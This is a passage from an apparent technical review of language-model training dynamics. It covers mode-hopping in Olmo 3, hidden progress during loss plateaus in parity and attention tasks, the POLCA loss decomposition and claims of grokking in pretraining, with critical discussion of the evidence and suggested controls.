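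The sharpest reversals come from much larger models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 on prompts with a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the prompt lists simple sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the series gets it wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping and found it in several other tests, including one where the labels in the prompt reverse the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative".

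They ruled out several simple explanations. The swings remained when they compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of counting correct ones. Performance on ten ordinary datasets was stable across the same checkpoints, so the models were not getting worse in general. One more training step changed almost nothing, even with a large learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

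Several differences could explain why Baherwani and colleagues found no reversals. Their models were far smaller and trained on much less text, while the swings in Olmo 3 continued after trillions of tokens. Most of their prompts also lack a strong rival answer, although the one about Mary and John has one. Wen and colleagues designed every prompt in the series tests so that two methods would give different answers. When a model answers 4 instead of 8 on one of these tests, it may still be able to subtract, and a small shift in the balance between two intact skills could change its answer. The stability on ordinary datasets fits this reading. For prompts like these, a binary search for the point of emergence would find one of several crossings and would not reveal the others.

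Wen and colleagues offer the related explanation that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which wins. In a small experiment, they continued training the 32-billion-parameter model on data that had been associated with one behaviour or the other in the original run. On the series test, the model settled into the intended behaviour with each selection but kept fluctuating with randomly chosen data. This is evidence that the data matters, but it does not show what changes inside the network. In the May 2026 blog post that first presented the work, Wen and colleagues described the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". The abstract of the September paper drops that phrase, and the evidence for the modes is mostly behavioural. The patching method from the Pythia study could help show what changes in the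 network. If attention patterns from the checkpoint at 2.21 trillion tokens restored subtraction in the one at 2.19 trillion, the earlier checkpoint would have kept most of what it needs for subtraction while failing to use it.

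## Progress that the loss does not show

During a plateau, a network may be making no progress or may be approaching a solution. Hidden progress is measurable change toward a solution inside the network while loss and accuracy stay flat. A progress measure tracks this change with a quantity computed from the network's weights or from its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces for a given input.

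Random search can produce a flat curve that ends in a jump, so such a curve is not evidence of hidden progress. Suppose a program repeatedly picks three of 50 positions at random and checks whether their parity matches the answers. Each try has a 1 in 19,600 chance of success, and 10,000 failures bring the program no closer to it. Its accuracy would still stay at chance and then jump to 100%.

Barak and colleagues therefore define a progress measure as any function of the state of training that helps predict how much longer learning will take. Random search has no such measure, because its remaining time never depends on its past. The definition also admits some uninteresting cases, such as the number of sets checked so far by a program that checks all possible sets in a fixed order.

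### Ruling out luck

Sparse parity is statistically easy but computationally hard, because a few examples determine the hidden positions but a nearly correct guess gives no hint of which they are. Barak and colleagues' networks learned small instances in n^O(k) steps, meaning that the number of steps grew as a power of the string length n, with an exponent at most proportional to the number of hidden positions k.

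A network that searched possible weight settings at random would need time that grows like 2^n. Going from 20 bits to 40 multiplies n³ by eight but 2^n by about a million. Randomly guessing sets of exactly k positions would also take about n^k tries, but nothing in the networks' design or starting weights restricts them to such sets.

The million repeated runs are more direct evidence against random search. With random search, about one run in a hundred would finish within a hundredth of the average time, but Barak and colleagues saw no runs finish near the start. They also varied the network's width from one neuron to three million. If each neuron were an independent guess, learning would keep speeding up in proportion to width, but beyond a certain width it hardly sped up.

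### The Fourier gap

To explain what the networks do during the plateau, Barak and colleagues analysed the first gradient. The argument is easiest if each bit is written as +1 or −1, because the parity of the hidden bits is then simply their product. Take one neuron that computes a weighted sum of the bits and outputs it if it is positive, and 0 otherwise (a ReLU). Let the loss be −y times the output, where y is the correct answer. Gradient descent then changes the weight on bit i in proportion to the average over all strings of

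y · xᵢ · a(x),

where a(x) is 1 if the neuron is active on the string x and 0 if it is not.

If bit i is one of the k hidden bits, then y contains the factor xᵢ. Since xᵢ · xᵢ = 1, y · xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 hidden bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. So the signal on a relevant weight is the correlation between the neuron's activity a(x) and a product of k − 1 bits, while the signal on an irrelevant weight involves k + 1 bits. Each correlation is a Fourier coefficient of a(x), and its order is the number of bits in the product. A Fourier gap exists if the coefficients of order k − 1 are larger in size than those of order k + 1. The gradient is then larger in size on the relevant weights than on the others, although the neuron cannot yet predict anything.

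Suppose there are five bits, the answer is x₁x₂, and all five weights equal 1. The neuron is active on the 16 of the 32 strings that have at least three bits equal to +1.

- For weight 1, y · x₁ = x₂. Among the active strings, x₂ is +1 in 11 and −1 in 5, so the average over all 32 strings is 6/32, or 3/16.
- For weight 3, y · x₃ = x₁x₂x₃. This product is +1 in 7 of the active strings and −1 in 9, so the average is −2/32, or −1/16.

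By symmetry, weight 2 receives the same signal as weight 1, and weights 4 and 5 the same as weight 3. The two signals are half of 3/8 and half of −1/8, which are Fourier coefficients of the majority function. That function is +1 or −1 depending on which value most of the bits have. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the two relevant weights to about 1.019 and lowers the others to about 0.994. The neuron is still active on the same 16 strings. The answer is +1 on eight of them and −1 on the other eight, so guessing the answer from the neuron's activity is still right half the time. A single neuron cannot compute a parity, but a network with several can build on this difference between the weights.

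The gap shrinks as strings get longer. For the majority function, it shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so distinguishing it from sampling noise takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. This is why the learning time is polynomial. The loss barely falls at first because, for small steps, it falls in proportion to the square of the gradient, while the weights move in proportion to the gradient itself.

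Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealized network whose weight growth can be calculated exactly. The network divides the string into k blocks with one hidden bit each, computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums. On average, only the weights on the hidden bits change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1, a hidden weight w follows dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. If each block has 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant ones add a random sum of typical size 10, which outweighs the hidden bit until its weight is about as large. The error therefore stays near 50% for most of the run while the weight grows faster and faster.

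The proof for ordinary networks covers fewer cases than the experiments. It assumes specially chosen starting weights, and batches so large that a single step exposes the hidden positions, whereas networks in the experiments learned from as little as one example per step. Barak and colleagues computed the gaps numerically for other starting weights and other types of neuron, and found many of comparable size. They also found that the gap tends to grow during training, which their theory does not explain.

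Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, tested whether a half-trained parity network contains information that another network can use. They trained a small student network on the predictions of a much larger teacher, for a parity of six bits out of 100. The teacher's accuracy rose from chance to perfect between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. The student learned first from one intermediate checkpoint and then from the finished teacher. It succeeded when the intermediate checkpoint came from the middle of the rise, at 10.2 million steps, but not from the beginning or the end. In the middle, the teacher's predictions correlated with the individual hidden bits, a clue that had nearly disappeared once the teacher was perfect. The early checkpoint's failure suggests that, after millions of steps on the plateau, the teacher's progress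 was still mostly in its weights and barely showed in its predictions.

### Attention during the plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for hidden progress in transformers. In their main task, the moving-window sum, the model reads 16 numbers and writes 16 more. The first output copies the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17. If the inputs begin 5, 14, 3, the outputs begin 5, 2, 0. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can solve the task perfectly. The correct attention pattern is obvious, since each output should draw only on the inputs it depends on.

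Their attention progress measure is the share of total attention, in absolute value, that falls on these correct positions. It rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 over the whole run. Part of the rise came before the loss dropped, between steps 50 and 150, when the measure clearly increased but the loss barely decreased. Gopalani and Hu describe the measure's value before the drop only as "nontrivial". This is hidden progress as in parity, except that the network finds positions with attention instead of input weights.

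The loss also did not show other changes during the plateau. The model soon got the first output right, which requires only copying, and tended to fill the remaining places with one repeated number. The vectors it used internally to represent different output positions became nearly parallel. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors, rose to about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. Both the repetition and the collapse were absent at the start, appeared within about 50 steps and began to recede before the loss fell.

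To test whether attention controls the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10, applied from the first step, made the network learn sooner, and the similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened the plateau and the collapse. They then fixed the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) at their final values and trained the rest from scratch, and the plateau disappeared. It remained when they fixed only the feedforward layers or only the embeddings. These interventions show that attention is a bottleneck, but they would have had the same effects if the network had been finding its attention pattern by chance. The evidence for hidden progress is the gradual rise of the attention measure in the unmodified run.

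Good attention may be useless until the other layers can use it, as another toy task shows. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a small BERT model to fill in missing entries of 7 × 7 matrices with a simple hidden structure. For about 15,000 steps, the model copied the visible entries and put zeros in the gaps, and then its error fell suddenly. At step 4,000, making all attention uniform had no effect on the error for missing entries, and inserting the attention weights from the end of training did not reduce it. The researchers tested the inserted weights without further training, whereas in the moving-window task the other layers could train with the correct attention in place. Whether attention looks like the bottleneck can therefore depend on when and how the experimenter supplies it.

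### What researchers have checked in Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu looked for repetition and representation collapse in language models. They posed 100 simple science questions to Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, had the models generate eight tokens for each question, and compared the final-layer representations. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and 0.43 at step 600.

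They did not compute the attention progress measure in either family, which would have required knowing the correct attention pattern for English, and they did not intervene on attention during pretraining. So the symptoms of the toy plateau occur in language models, but their proposed cause is untested there. In language models, the symptoms also appear without a plateau, since the loss normally falls steeply in the first few hundred steps. They may have a simpler explanation. Chang and colleagues found that language models first predict from overall word frequency, and a model that ignores context in this way would have similar representations at every position and keep producing a common token.

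In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) independently found an early collapse and repetitive output in Pythia and OLMo models. The collapse coincided with warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate increases from near zero. The toy model collapsed with a constant learning rate, so collapse doesn't require warm-up, but warm-up could still affect its timing or severity in pretraining. Training the same language model with different warm-up lengths would help test this.

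The best evidence of hidden progress in pretrained language models concerns induction heads, which rely on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured both in five Pythia runs. After about 1.07 billion tokens, the strongest previous-token head already put 0.37 of its attention on the preceding token, about ten times the baseline, but the models predicted a repeated random sequence almost no better than a new one. By the next checkpoint tested, at about 2.1 billion tokens, repetition lowered their loss on the sequence by about 14 bits per token. OLMo 2 had a previous-token head but no sign of copying at 1 billion tokens, and could copy by its next checkpoint at 21 billion. The previous-token head also appeared before copying in the first OLMo generation.

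This is a case of transfer in occurrence, with some support for transfer in mechanism. In the experiment by Olsson and colleagues, induction appeared earlier when the model was given information about the previous token directly, so the early head probably contributes to the later skill. Baherwani and colleagues found that patching a few attention heads could bring out a skill before the model had acquired it, so much of what the skill required was already in place. But the progress is less hidden than in parity, because the total loss is falling and only the measure of the skill is flat.

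A skill can also get worse while the total loss falls. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks the accuracy of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Accuracy fell below chance and then recovered. Meanwhile, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000 (in natural-log units).

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

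A loss curve averages over many examples, and each change in it comes from movement in millions of weights at once. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that breakthroughs occur throughout training but that this aggregation hides them. Its method, POLCA, separates the loss by example and by direction in weight space, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to the weights. Separating by direction is meant to handle examples that depend on several skills, a difficulty Michaud and colleagues had when looking for quanta in individual tokens.

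For a training step that moves the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, POLCA credits direction b with a change in the loss on example x of approximately

(b · ∇L(x; θₜ)) × (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)),

plus a small correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the loss along b, and the second is the distance that the weights moved along b. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.1, the direction gets credit for lowering the loss by 0.2. Adding up the credits over time gives one curve for each example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

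The result depends on which directions the researcher chooses. At each checkpoint in turn, Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the direction in which the average loss curved most sharply, among those perpendicular to the directions already chosen. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over training, and for each remaining direction they discarded the examples whose loss rose along it.

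The first test of POLCA used a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. In 358 + 267 = 625, the middle digit of the answer requires 5 + 6 and a 1 carried from the units. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the digits that need a carry. In the best cluster, only 51% of the digits needed a carry, roughly the proportion expected without clustering. With POLCA, the best cluster reached 97% and contained about three quarters of the carrying digits under consideration. POLCA therefore recovered a known skill that the ordinary loss curves had not revealed.

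Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on appositive noun phrases (a second noun phrase that renames the first) moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases that were not appositive, such as items in a list. Several clusters changed suddenly along their direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens changed smoothly. The whole run used about 115 million tokens, which Pythia's training covers in fewer than 60 steps, so these results concern early language learning in a small model.

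The method could in principle have created the sudden changes. Any smooth curve can be written as the sum of two abrupt ones, with a sudden fall in one cancelling a sudden rise in the other. An abrupt change along one direction may therefore not reflect any abrupt change in the model's predictions. Dropping the examples whose loss rises along a direction makes this harder to notice, because it removes some of the cancelling curves. In the Wikipedia model, this step removed more than half of the tokens for an average direction.

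The definition of a breakthrough is also lenient. Kangaslahti and colleagues place it where a curve's acceleration is greatest, and even a gentle curve has such a point. For the addition model, they count a breakthrough as hidden if this point falls on average after step 1,000, when the total loss has levelled off. The count therefore depends on how late the sharpest bend comes, not how sharp it is.

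When random directions replaced the chosen ones on the addition task, the best carrying cluster was still 90% pure, so the discovery of carrying does not depend much on the choice of directions. But the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough fell from 35.5% to 3.1%. This drop is consistent with two explanations. The loss is likely to change sharply along directions of high curvature, so selecting them may favour abrupt curves. Alternatively, the breakthroughs may be real, and a random direction may mix so many of them that their sum looks smooth.

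The clustering results are open to similar doubts. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings to work well on addition, where they knew the skills, and then used similar settings for English. The 97% is the best result from many clusters. English has no comparable list of skills, and the test with random directions covers only addition, so it's unclear how many of the 22 directions would have had a simple description by chance. An intervention would be more convincing. If undoing the movement along the carrying direction made the model worse at carrying without affecting other digits, that would show that the direction has a role in the skill, which clustering alone can't show.

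### When nobody knows the solution

Most of the progress measures so far depend on knowing how the task is solved. The attention measure requires knowing which positions the model should attend to, and Nanda and colleagues built theirs for modular addition only after working out the network's algorithm. For most language model skills, a progress measure would have to work without this knowledge.

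Barak and colleagues proposed measuring progress by the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value. If the data contain nothing to learn, a weight drifts back and forth, and its distance grows roughly as the square root of time. A consistent signal moves the weight in proportion to time, so this movement eventually exceeds the drift. In their parity experiments, the distance grew visibly while the loss was flat, and they could compute it without knowing which positions were relevant. In pretraining, however, the model is always learning something, which keeps the weights moving, so the measure could not show which skill the model was about to acquire.

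Measures of geometry have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues computed the effective rank of a model's representations, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. If the variation is spread evenly over three directions, the effective rank is 3. In Pythia and OLMo models, the effective rank fell at first, then rose, then fell again, while the loss fell almost steadily. Accuracy on a set of trivia questions improved mainly during the second fall in rank. The loss curve does not show these changes in rank, but they coincide with so many other changes that their connection to any one skill is uncertain.

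A change in the rank of a model's weights should be interpreted with caution, because it can reflect the training settings. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small OLMo-style models with varied settings and measured the effective rank of the output layer's weights. Better models tended to have a higher rank, but models with nearly equal losses could have very different ranks. Batch size and weight decay strongly influenced the rank, often without a matching change in performance. Earlier researchers had attributed the late deterioration of small Pythia models to low rank, but Kulkarni and colleagues trained one model to a very low rank without any such deterioration. They compared different models instead of following one through training, so their result does not contradict the phases that Li and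 colleagues describe.

Researchers can also measure what a model's predictions depend on. Panigrahi and colleagues hid a word from BERT and recorded how much its prediction changed when they hid the neighbouring words as well. The dependence on close neighbours rose to a peak and then declined as the model learned to use more distant context. They found this pattern both with a synthetic grammar and with text from Wikipedia and books. Computing this measure doesn't require knowing the model's algorithm. But the peak came in the middle of the rapid fall in loss, so it would be a late warning of that fall.

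Liu and colleagues also used internal representations, but to compare tasks. They extracted a vector for each task from a model's activations and found that tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. They could therefore use the curves of related tasks to predict the curve of a composite task they had not evaluated. This method doesn't require knowing the algorithm the model learns, but it does require measuring the related tasks throughout training. Because the prediction is based on other tasks, it does not by itself reveal progress toward the new skill before the model can perform it.

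A progress measure intended as a warning should also be tested on runs where the model never acquires the skill. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, varying only the seed. Runs that developed a previous-token head earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the head gave a median warning of 975 steps. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction, and trained ten models on it under conditions that prevented induction. All ten developed the previous-token head, so the measure gave a false warning in every run.

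The false alarms disappeared when the forecast also required copying to improve slightly at the same time. A measure based on general geometric properties, which needed no knowledge of the solution, did worse. It had seemed to predict grokking tens of thousands of steps ahead, but in a confirmation test it mostly detected Howe's changes to the training procedure. The successful forecasts depended on knowing in advance which head to watch, and researchers have no comparable precursor to watch for most of the skills a language model acquires.

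## Generalization long after memorization

During the plateaus described so far, a network does badly on all examples, including those it trains on. In grokking, the network has already fitted its training examples but still fails on new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97, where 5/2 is 51 because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out from the examples how the numbers relate.

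Training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the problems, which the model had not seen, barely improved until step 100,000 and approached 100% only after about a million steps. At 512 problems per step, the model needed roughly 110 passes through the training set to fit it and 110,000 to generalize. The loss on unseen problems rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall. Such a long rise would normally suggest that further training is harmful.

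*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) defines the delay between memorization and generalization as t₄ − t₂, where t₂ is the first step with 100% training accuracy and t₄ is the first with 100% accuracy on held-out examples. The definition requires a fixed training set and a held-out set from the same task.

### Data, weight decay and starting weights

The delay before generalization is much shorter with more training data. Power and colleagues trained a network on part of a table of products of permutations of five objects. When the training set was about 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the time five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose almost together. *Critical Data Size of Language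 Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports a similar pattern for modular addition. Past a critical amount of data, the time to generalize fell from 3,500 steps to 500, about as long as it took to fit the training examples.

Weight decay shortens the delay, but researchers disagree about whether grokking requires it. Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay or similar regularization to grok, and *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) also concludes that weight decay determines whether grokking happens. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) concludes the opposite for a simpler model that can be analysed mathematically. Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay.

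Some of this disagreement may come from when experimenters stop training. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fitted a law to 297 runs that did grok. Leaving out the factors for network size and learning rate, the time to generalize was

T ∝ D^(−2.04) λ^(−0.64),

where D is the fraction of the data used for training and λ is the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the time by about three quarters, and a tenth of the weight decay makes it more than four times as long. A run with weak weight decay may therefore seem never to generalize because the experimenter stopped it too early.

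Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked weight decay to the starting weights. They plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. Training loss was low at every size above some minimum, so its curve looked like an L, while test loss was low only in a middle range, like a U. A network that starts with large weights can fit the training set immediately and generalize only after its weights have shrunk into the middle range. If nothing opposes weight decay, shrinking the weights by a factor r takes about

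ln r / (ηλ)

steps, where η is the learning rate. At Power and colleagues' usual settings (η = 0.001, λ = 1), shrinking to an eighth takes about 2,100 steps, and with λ = 0.1 it takes 21,000. By adjusting such conditions, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic.

Shrinking weights can't be the whole explanation for the delay before generalization. If they were, the delay would be inversely proportional to the weight decay strength λ, but the fitted exponent is only −0.64. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) also reports that a network trained with a different penalty generalized on modular addition while the Euclidean norm of its weights rose. Training conditions still matter a great deal. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that even linear regression with weight decay can overfit,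 predict poorly on new data for a long time, and then generalize, and that changing the settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

### Memorizing faster than generalizing

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorization and generalization. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division and recorded how long each took to generalize. They also trained the same models on equally large datasets with random answers, which can only be memorized. Small models generalized with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training set. Only larger models showed a delay in every run, starting at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing.

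More data slows memorization. From their fitted curves, Song and Ye predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently once the prime p exceeded about 168. They then tested p = 197 and p = 199, and no model size showed a delay in all ten runs. At p = 199 the training set has only 19,701 problems. A pretraining corpus usually contains far more information than the model's weights can store, so on this account a model should not grok the corpus as a whole, though it could still grok a small part that recurs many times.

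Nanda and colleagues distinguished grokking from abrupt learning by varying only the amount of training data. They trained models on random sequences that contained repeated stretches. Performance changed sharply whether the models saw new sequences at every step or a limited set, but a clear gap between training and test loss appeared only with the limited set.

### Why a single pass breaks the definition

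Language model training typically makes one pass or less through its corpus, as *The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes. The model then predicts each batch of text before the weights have had any chance to adapt to it. If θₜ is the set of weights at step t and the batch Bₜ is a random sample of new text, then

E[ℓ(θₜ; Bₜ)] = L(θₜ),

where ℓ is the loss on the batch and L is the expected loss on unseen text. In other words, the training loss is already a test loss, and the two curves differ only by sampling noise. There is no step t₂ at which the model has fitted its training set but not yet generalized.

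Regularization is also less needed when little of the training text repeats. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, made language models worse when they were trained for a single pass over the data.

*Agentic Large Language Models* presents grokking as a possible response to the shortage of high-quality text, since a model might find a more general solution by training much longer on the same data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) gives some evidence about the early part of such training. It trained models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters for up to 12 passes on 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter. Test loss was lowest after four or six passes on web text and after about three on code, then rose. This looks like ordinary overfitting. Twelve passes is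 too few to rule out a later recovery, since the division network needed tens of thousands, but a recovery that late would take far too much compute to make up for missing text.

### Local delays in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, changed the definition of grokking so that they could look for it in nearly single-pass training. They studied OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 64 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects 8 of them for each token. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints, they measured the loss on 10,000 pretraining passages in each of four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

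They count passage i as memorized from the earliest checkpoint after which it always satisfies

ℓᵢ(θₜ) ≤ ε and |ℓᵢ(θₜ) − ℓᵢ(θ_T)| ≤ 0.05,

where T is the final checkpoint. The loss must be low and already close to its final value. They set ε separately for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the passages would qualify before the end.

Li and colleagues measured generalization with benchmark questions. The raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly, so they gave each one a short round of instruction tuning (further training on example requests and answers). They dated generalization on a question to the earliest checkpoint from which the model kept answering it correctly, allowing one later error as long as average accuracy stayed above 80%. They focused on questions that met this standard before pretraining ended.

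They then grouped passages by the step at which the model memorized them, and questions by the step at which it began to answer them reliably. They converted the texts into vectors that represent meaning and computed the average similarity between each group of passages and each group of questions. Finally, they used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one matching between groups with the highest total similarity.

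The conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), shows four examples from mathematics, each pairing training passages with test questions. The model memorized the passages at steps 5,000, 125,000, 245,000 and 370,000, and began answering the matching questions reliably at steps 125,000, 490,000, 615,000 and 855,000, respectively. The delay grew with each pair, from 120,000 to 485,000 steps. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, because it happens at different times for different groups of data. They state that global grokking, in which a model memorizes most training data together and most test performance jumps together later, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

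### Expert pathways

Li and colleagues also looked for internal changes after the loss on a passage had settled. For each passage, they ranked the experts in each layer by average routing weight and kept the highest-ranked ones until their combined weight passed 0.7. The passage's pathway is the list of these experts, layer by layer. The distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. If one layer uses experts 3, 1 and 5 for one passage and 3 and 5 for another, that layer adds one deletion.

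Pathways within a domain first became less similar and then, after memorization, more similar, especially in the early layers. The experts chosen for a single passage also became more consistent between neighbouring layers. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations of about 0.92 to 0.99, while training loss did not. A 55-million-parameter model showed similar trends.

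These correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its steady rise. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate strongly. The distance between mathematics and code passages did not steadily fall, which is evidence against a purely general drift. But nobody altered the routing to see whether generalization changed with it, so the pathways may accompany better performance without causing it.

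### Could the selection create the delay?

It is doubtful that the model had memorized these passages. In the chemistry domain, Li and colleagues tried values of ε from 1.5 to 2.0. In natural-log units, a loss of 2.0 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric mean), and 1.5 means about 22%. A model that could recite the passage would be near 100%. Memorization is especially doubtful for the first group, because by step 5,000 the model had gone through less than half a percent of its training. Unless the sampled passages came unusually early in the data, it had not yet seen most of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that loss can settle before the model reaches a passage, and that earlier work might call this generalization. The delay they report may therefore be between two kinds of generalization, predicting familiar sorts of text and answering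 questions.

The selection also guarantees much of the shape of the curves. The passages in a group were selected for having low, stable loss after step p, and the questions for becoming reliably correct at step q. Any pair with q later than p will therefore show a plateau followed by a jump, even if the passages and questions are unrelated. Even random guessing can produce such a jump. A model that guessed independently at each checkpoint on 10,000 four-option questions would get about 156 of them right at all of the last three checkpoints. Those questions would count as learned, and their average accuracy would rise sharply.

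The evidence for a real delay therefore depends on how the passages are matched to the questions. Suppose there are nine groups of each, one for every checkpoint except the last, and they are matched at random. The four earliest groups of passages would all come before their questions about 21% of the time. They would do so with the questions in the same order as the passages only about 2% of the time, so the order is unlikely to be chance unless someone picked the four pairs because they showed it. But a simpler explanation than delayed generalization is that passages that are hard to predict resemble questions that are hard to answer.

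A good control would apply the same loss criterion to similar passages that OLMoE never trained on. If the loss on those passages settled at the same steps, the criterion would not be measuring memorization. Shuffling the matches many times would show how long the delays would be by chance. Li and colleagues could also select questions using one set of prompts and plot accuracy on another, which would reveal jumps due to lucky guesses. They varied ε and the stability threshold, and the pathway trends remained, but this doesn't address how they selected questions.

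### Phrases the model has and has not seen

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize the OLMoE study for defining grokking by training loss alone, with no validation set. They also object that it tested models after fine-tuning, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the effect. Their own experiment does compare seen and unseen examples. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

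From each pair, Muckatira and colleagues extracted the phrase that contains the contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either version appeared word for word in the training text, then compared when accuracy reached 80% on exposed and unexposed pairs. In the 60-million-parameter model, exposed pairs reached 80% 100 to 900 steps earlier on five grammatical phenomena, and there was no lag on a sixth. To check whether group size explained the lags, they randomly divided the pairs 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. For the five phenomena, most runs had lags larger than chance would produce.

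This is a better control than anything in the OLMoE study, but random division doesn't balance the difficulty of the pairs. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to contain more common words, and a model may be more accurate on common words even if it hasn't seen the exact phrase. Two groups of unequal difficulty will usually reach 80% at different times even if the model improves steadily on both. The exposed group also includes phrases from any of the 2,000 steps, so the model may have seen some of them only after its accuracy on that group had passed 80%. Inserting randomly chosen phrases into the training text would solve both problems.

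Muckatira and colleagues began with 67 sets of sentence pairs, removed those that were too easy, too hard or unsuitable for the method, and kept five of the remaining six because they showed a lag, so their result shows that such lags occur, but not how common they are. These lags are also very different from the original one, in which Power and colleagues' network took about a thousand times as long to generalize as to fit its training set. They last at most 900 steps, and the model has not fitted the exposed pairs by repetition.

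Fine-tuning is closer to the original grokking conditions because it often repeats a small dataset. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* studies models fine-tuned on mathematics and defines memorization strictly, as exact copying of the reasoning steps in the training data. Performance on new problems depended closely on how accurate the model was on training problems before it began copying. Most of the useful learning in these models seems to come before memorization, rather than long after it as in grokking.

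### Which senses of transfer have support

These studies do not establish that grokking, as Power and colleagues defined it, occurs in language models. They show that language models can improve on some tests after related text has become easy to predict, which is a weaker finding. Li and colleagues did not find global grokking, which is evidence against transfer in prevalence. Transfer in mechanism also has little support, since nobody has shown that a memorized solution gives way to a general one in these models. Even in small networks there may be more than one mechanism. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that never memorizes its data, yet the gap between its training and test error closes late and suddenly. The paper suggests that the term "grokking" may cover several distinct phenomena.

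No numerical law for the delay between memorization and generalization has carried over to pretraining, and nobody has tested whether the interventions that shorten the delay in toy tasks also shorten it in pretraining. One prediction from the toy results has succeeded. The delay shrinks as data grows, so there should be little delay when a model trains on a large corpus in a single pass. A more demanding test would add a fixed set of modular sums to a language model's pretraining text, repeat them, and withhold the remaining sums. This would restore the distinction between training and test examples without changing the rest of pretraining.

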